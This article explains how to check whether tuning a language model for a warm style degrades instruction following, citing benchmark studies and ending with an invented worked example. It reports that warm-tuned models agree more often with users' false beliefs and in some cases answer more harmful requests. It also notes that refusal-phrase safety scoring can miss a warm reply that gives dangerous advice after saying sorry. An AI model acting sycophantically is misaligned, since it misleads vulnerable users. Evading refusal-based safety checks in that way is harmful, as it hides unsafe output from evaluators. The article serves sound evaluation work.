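These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But their results vary widely, and the smaller Qwen models usually kept to their default patterns when instructed to depart from them. The versions that reason before answering did better, perhaps because the reasoning can identify the unusual request before the answer begins.

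The overall score is hard to interpret, partly because some developers would be glad of a low score on the questions that ask for wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero on those. The researchers don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test. The formatting questions are more relevant to tone, but only 41 of them are in English. With that few questions, a single model's score of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±15 points.

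None of the eight types covers warmth, so a warm model could keep its score and still be unable to stop sounding warm when asked. A developer can adapt the test by giving the tuned and stock models instructions that oppose the new style. For a warm assistant, these might be "answer in one formal sentence", "no greeting, no emojis" or "tell me bluntly what is wrong with this plan".

### Rewordings and longer conversations

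A drop might also depend on the exact wording of IFEval's prompts. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Three rephrase the prompt, three add an instruction that doesn't conflict with the original ones, and three change a detail such as the word limit. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings for 90.4% of the prompts, and the original and all three variants with an added instruction for 86.5%.

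GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but only 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of each. Part of this drop comes from requiring ten passes instead of one. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that because its failures cluster on the harder prompts. The all-versions score is therefore useful for comparing models with each other, but not for comparison with an ordinary IFEval score. It can also change how models rank. Gemma 3 27B came 17th of 26 open models on the original prompts and seventh when every version had to pass.

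The average pass rate over all ten versions is more informative for comparing a tuned model with its parent. If the tuned model's score drops about as much on the rewordings as on the original prompts, the model has probably become worse at that kind of instruction. If the score drops only on the original prompts, the parent may have been unusually well fitted to their wording.

Scores on single requests are also weak evidence of how well a model follows instructions in longer conversations. IFBench has a version in which the user makes a request, receives an answer and then asks for a rewrite that meets a new constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on either single requests or such conversations. With IFEval's constraints, the model trained on conversations scored five points higher in conversations (90.2 against 85.2) but nearly eight points lower on single requests (81.5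 against 89.1). A developer whose users mostly revise drafts would prefer the model trained on conversations, despite its lower score on single requests.

Neither version of IFBench tests whether a model follows its system prompt when a user's requests conflict with it. A developer can test this with SysBench, which has 500 items from real multi-turn conversations, or preferably with the product's own system prompt if it has one. Both models should run with the same prompt, because a persona prompt can lower accuracy, as it did in the experiments with Lestat and HAL 9000.

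### Losses that leave IFEval unchanged

Li and colleagues also tested SPAR, a training method in which a model learns from corrected versions of its own mistakes. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's score by one point on their IFEval prompts and by seven on IFBench, but on FollowBench, which includes instructions about style and situation, the score fell from 50.9 to 29.6. Testing this model only with checking programs would have shown an improvement and missed that drop. The researchers ran SPAR for comparison with their own method and may not have found its best settings.

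In *CapTrack* (2026), Thede, Winzeck and colleagues looked for such losses more systematically. They trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, Qwen3 Next 80B gained 0.7% on IFEval and 0.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, but lost 16.4% on multilingual robustness. These changes are relative to the original score, so a 16.4% loss would take a score of 80 down to about 67.

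The same model also became 4.3% less verbose, which many lawyers would welcome. Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are matters of preference, so they measure a model's default verbosity, hedging and formatting separately from its ability to follow instructions. This separation suits style tuning, which is meant to change the defaults without affecting that ability.

The most relevant losses come from training for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies rewritten to be warmer, as described in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the version of their study that *Nature* published in April. The models made two passes through those replies, after which their warmth levelled off. Aggressive settings are an unlikely cause of the harm, because the learning rate for the open-weight models was a fifth of that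 in the human-like study, after adjusting for how LoRA scales its updates.

Error rates rose by about seven points on average across four sets of up to 500 questions. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The rises of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract are well above this average for plain questions.

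The warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they agreed more often with users who were wrong. When the user added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. On questions without a false belief, the gap grew from 7.4 points to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect, so some of the loss can appear without changing the weights. Shorter answers don't explain much of it, since Ibrahim and colleagues still found a rise of 7.0 points after adjusting for length. IFEval doesn't check facts, so it would miss this loss.

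It is less clear whether warmth also makes models less safe. In a June follow-up, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained four small models on warm replies made in much the same way. They also tried a second dataset with blunt, sceptical users and warm but calming replies. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model appeared to answer.

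| Training | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

Training on ordinary warm replies raised the rate in two models and lowered it in the other two, although Cheung and Yang present warmth training as a threat to safety. The second dataset did better than ordinary warm replies in all four models, which suggests that the harm depends on the examples as well as the warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear change in refusals on a different test.

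Style may also distort the safety score, which counts an answer as harmful unless it contains one of about 30 refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If a warm model begins "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then gives the dangerous advice, its answer would count as safe. Style can lower IFEval scores by interfering with automatic checks in a similar way, but here it could make the warm model look better.

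In explaining why they avoided multiple-choice tests, Cheung and Yang write that warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the answer format. They give no figures for this, but it is a rare direct report that a warm style can interfere with a format that a program reads.

### Software readers and human readers

How much a format failure matters depends on who or what reads the answer. If a service feeds 10,000 answers a day into other software, a two-point drop means 200 more failures a day. The software can often detect the problem and ask again, but each retry takes time and money. Developers of such systems have good reason to treat any reliable drop as serious.

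In a companion chat, the same drop may hardly matter. Few people ask a companion to avoid commas or end on an exact phrase, and a user who enjoys the voice won't object to an extra "You've got this!" Giving up a popular voice to recover those points would make the product worse for its users.

Companion users still give instructions, such as "don't give me advice, just listen", "stop using my name" or "keep it short". IFEval covers few of these, so a small drop in score is weak evidence that the model still follows them. Sycophancy also matters more in companion apps than in most software, because lonely or unhappy users are likely to express the feelings that made warm models less accurate.

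Both people and programs read a general assistant's output, and a single average can't show how much a drop affects each. The developer could report results for conversation and machine-readable output separately, or use the warm model only for conversation and keep the original model for machine-readable output.

### From a three-point drop to a decision

Suppose a company tunes an 8-billion-parameter model to sound warm, for use in a companion app and in software that turns customer emails into JSON support tickets. The tuned model scores 72.1% on IFEval at prompt level (this and all other figures here are invented). The checks are ordered roughly from least to most work, so that a faulty test doesn't lead to weeks of retraining.

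1. Reproduce the baseline. The parent's model card lists 77%, which suggests a five-point drop. When the company runs the parent itself with the same software and settings, it scores 75.0%, or 406 prompts out of 541. The tuned model passes 390, so the drop is three points.

2. Compare the models prompt by prompt. The tuned model fails 34 prompts that its parent passed and passes 18 that its parent failed. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

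3. Read the failures. In 15 of the 34 lost prompts, a greeting or sign-off appears where the prompt ruled it out. In four, the closing phrase is correct but in bold, which most readers would accept. Seven answers contain forbidden commas or run over a word limit, and the other eight show no connection with the voice. The company also reads the 18 gains, in case the new voice helped with some instructions.

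4. Split the scores by instruction type. The pass rate for exact endings and repeated requests falls from 88% to 74%, while the other groups change by no more than two points. Under the loose rule, the net loss shrinks from 16 prompts to five. Both results support the impression from reading that greetings and sign-offs cause most of the drop.

5. Run the neutral-answer control. The company trains three warm copies and three neutral ones. The neutral copies pass 401 prompts on average and the warm ones 390, so about 11 of the 16 lost prompts go with the tone and five with the training itself.

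6. Try a second benchmark. On IFBench, the number of passes falls from 75 to 72 out of 300, which is too small a change to settle anything. Rewordings of the IFEval prompts are more useful. Averaged over ten versions of each prompt, the drop is 2.8 points, so it doesn't depend on the original wording.

7. Test the instructions that real users give. The company collects 400 requests from each product, with the users' permission, and runs both models on them with the product's own system prompt.

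The results of the last step differ between the two products. In the ticket software, the number of invalid JSON outputs rises from 2 to 21 out of 400, nearly always because the model adds a greeting. The company keeps using the stock model there until it has added training examples that return bare JSON, and then repeats the checks.

In the companion app, most instructions ask for shorter answers or fewer emojis. The parent model follows 375 of the 400 instructions and the warm model follows 371, a difference the company had decided in advance to accept. The company also tests something IFEval doesn't measure, which is how often each model agrees with a user's false belief. Across 200 factual questions that each include such a belief, the parent agrees with 20 and the warm model with 41. The company therefore delays the release to add examples of warm disagreement.
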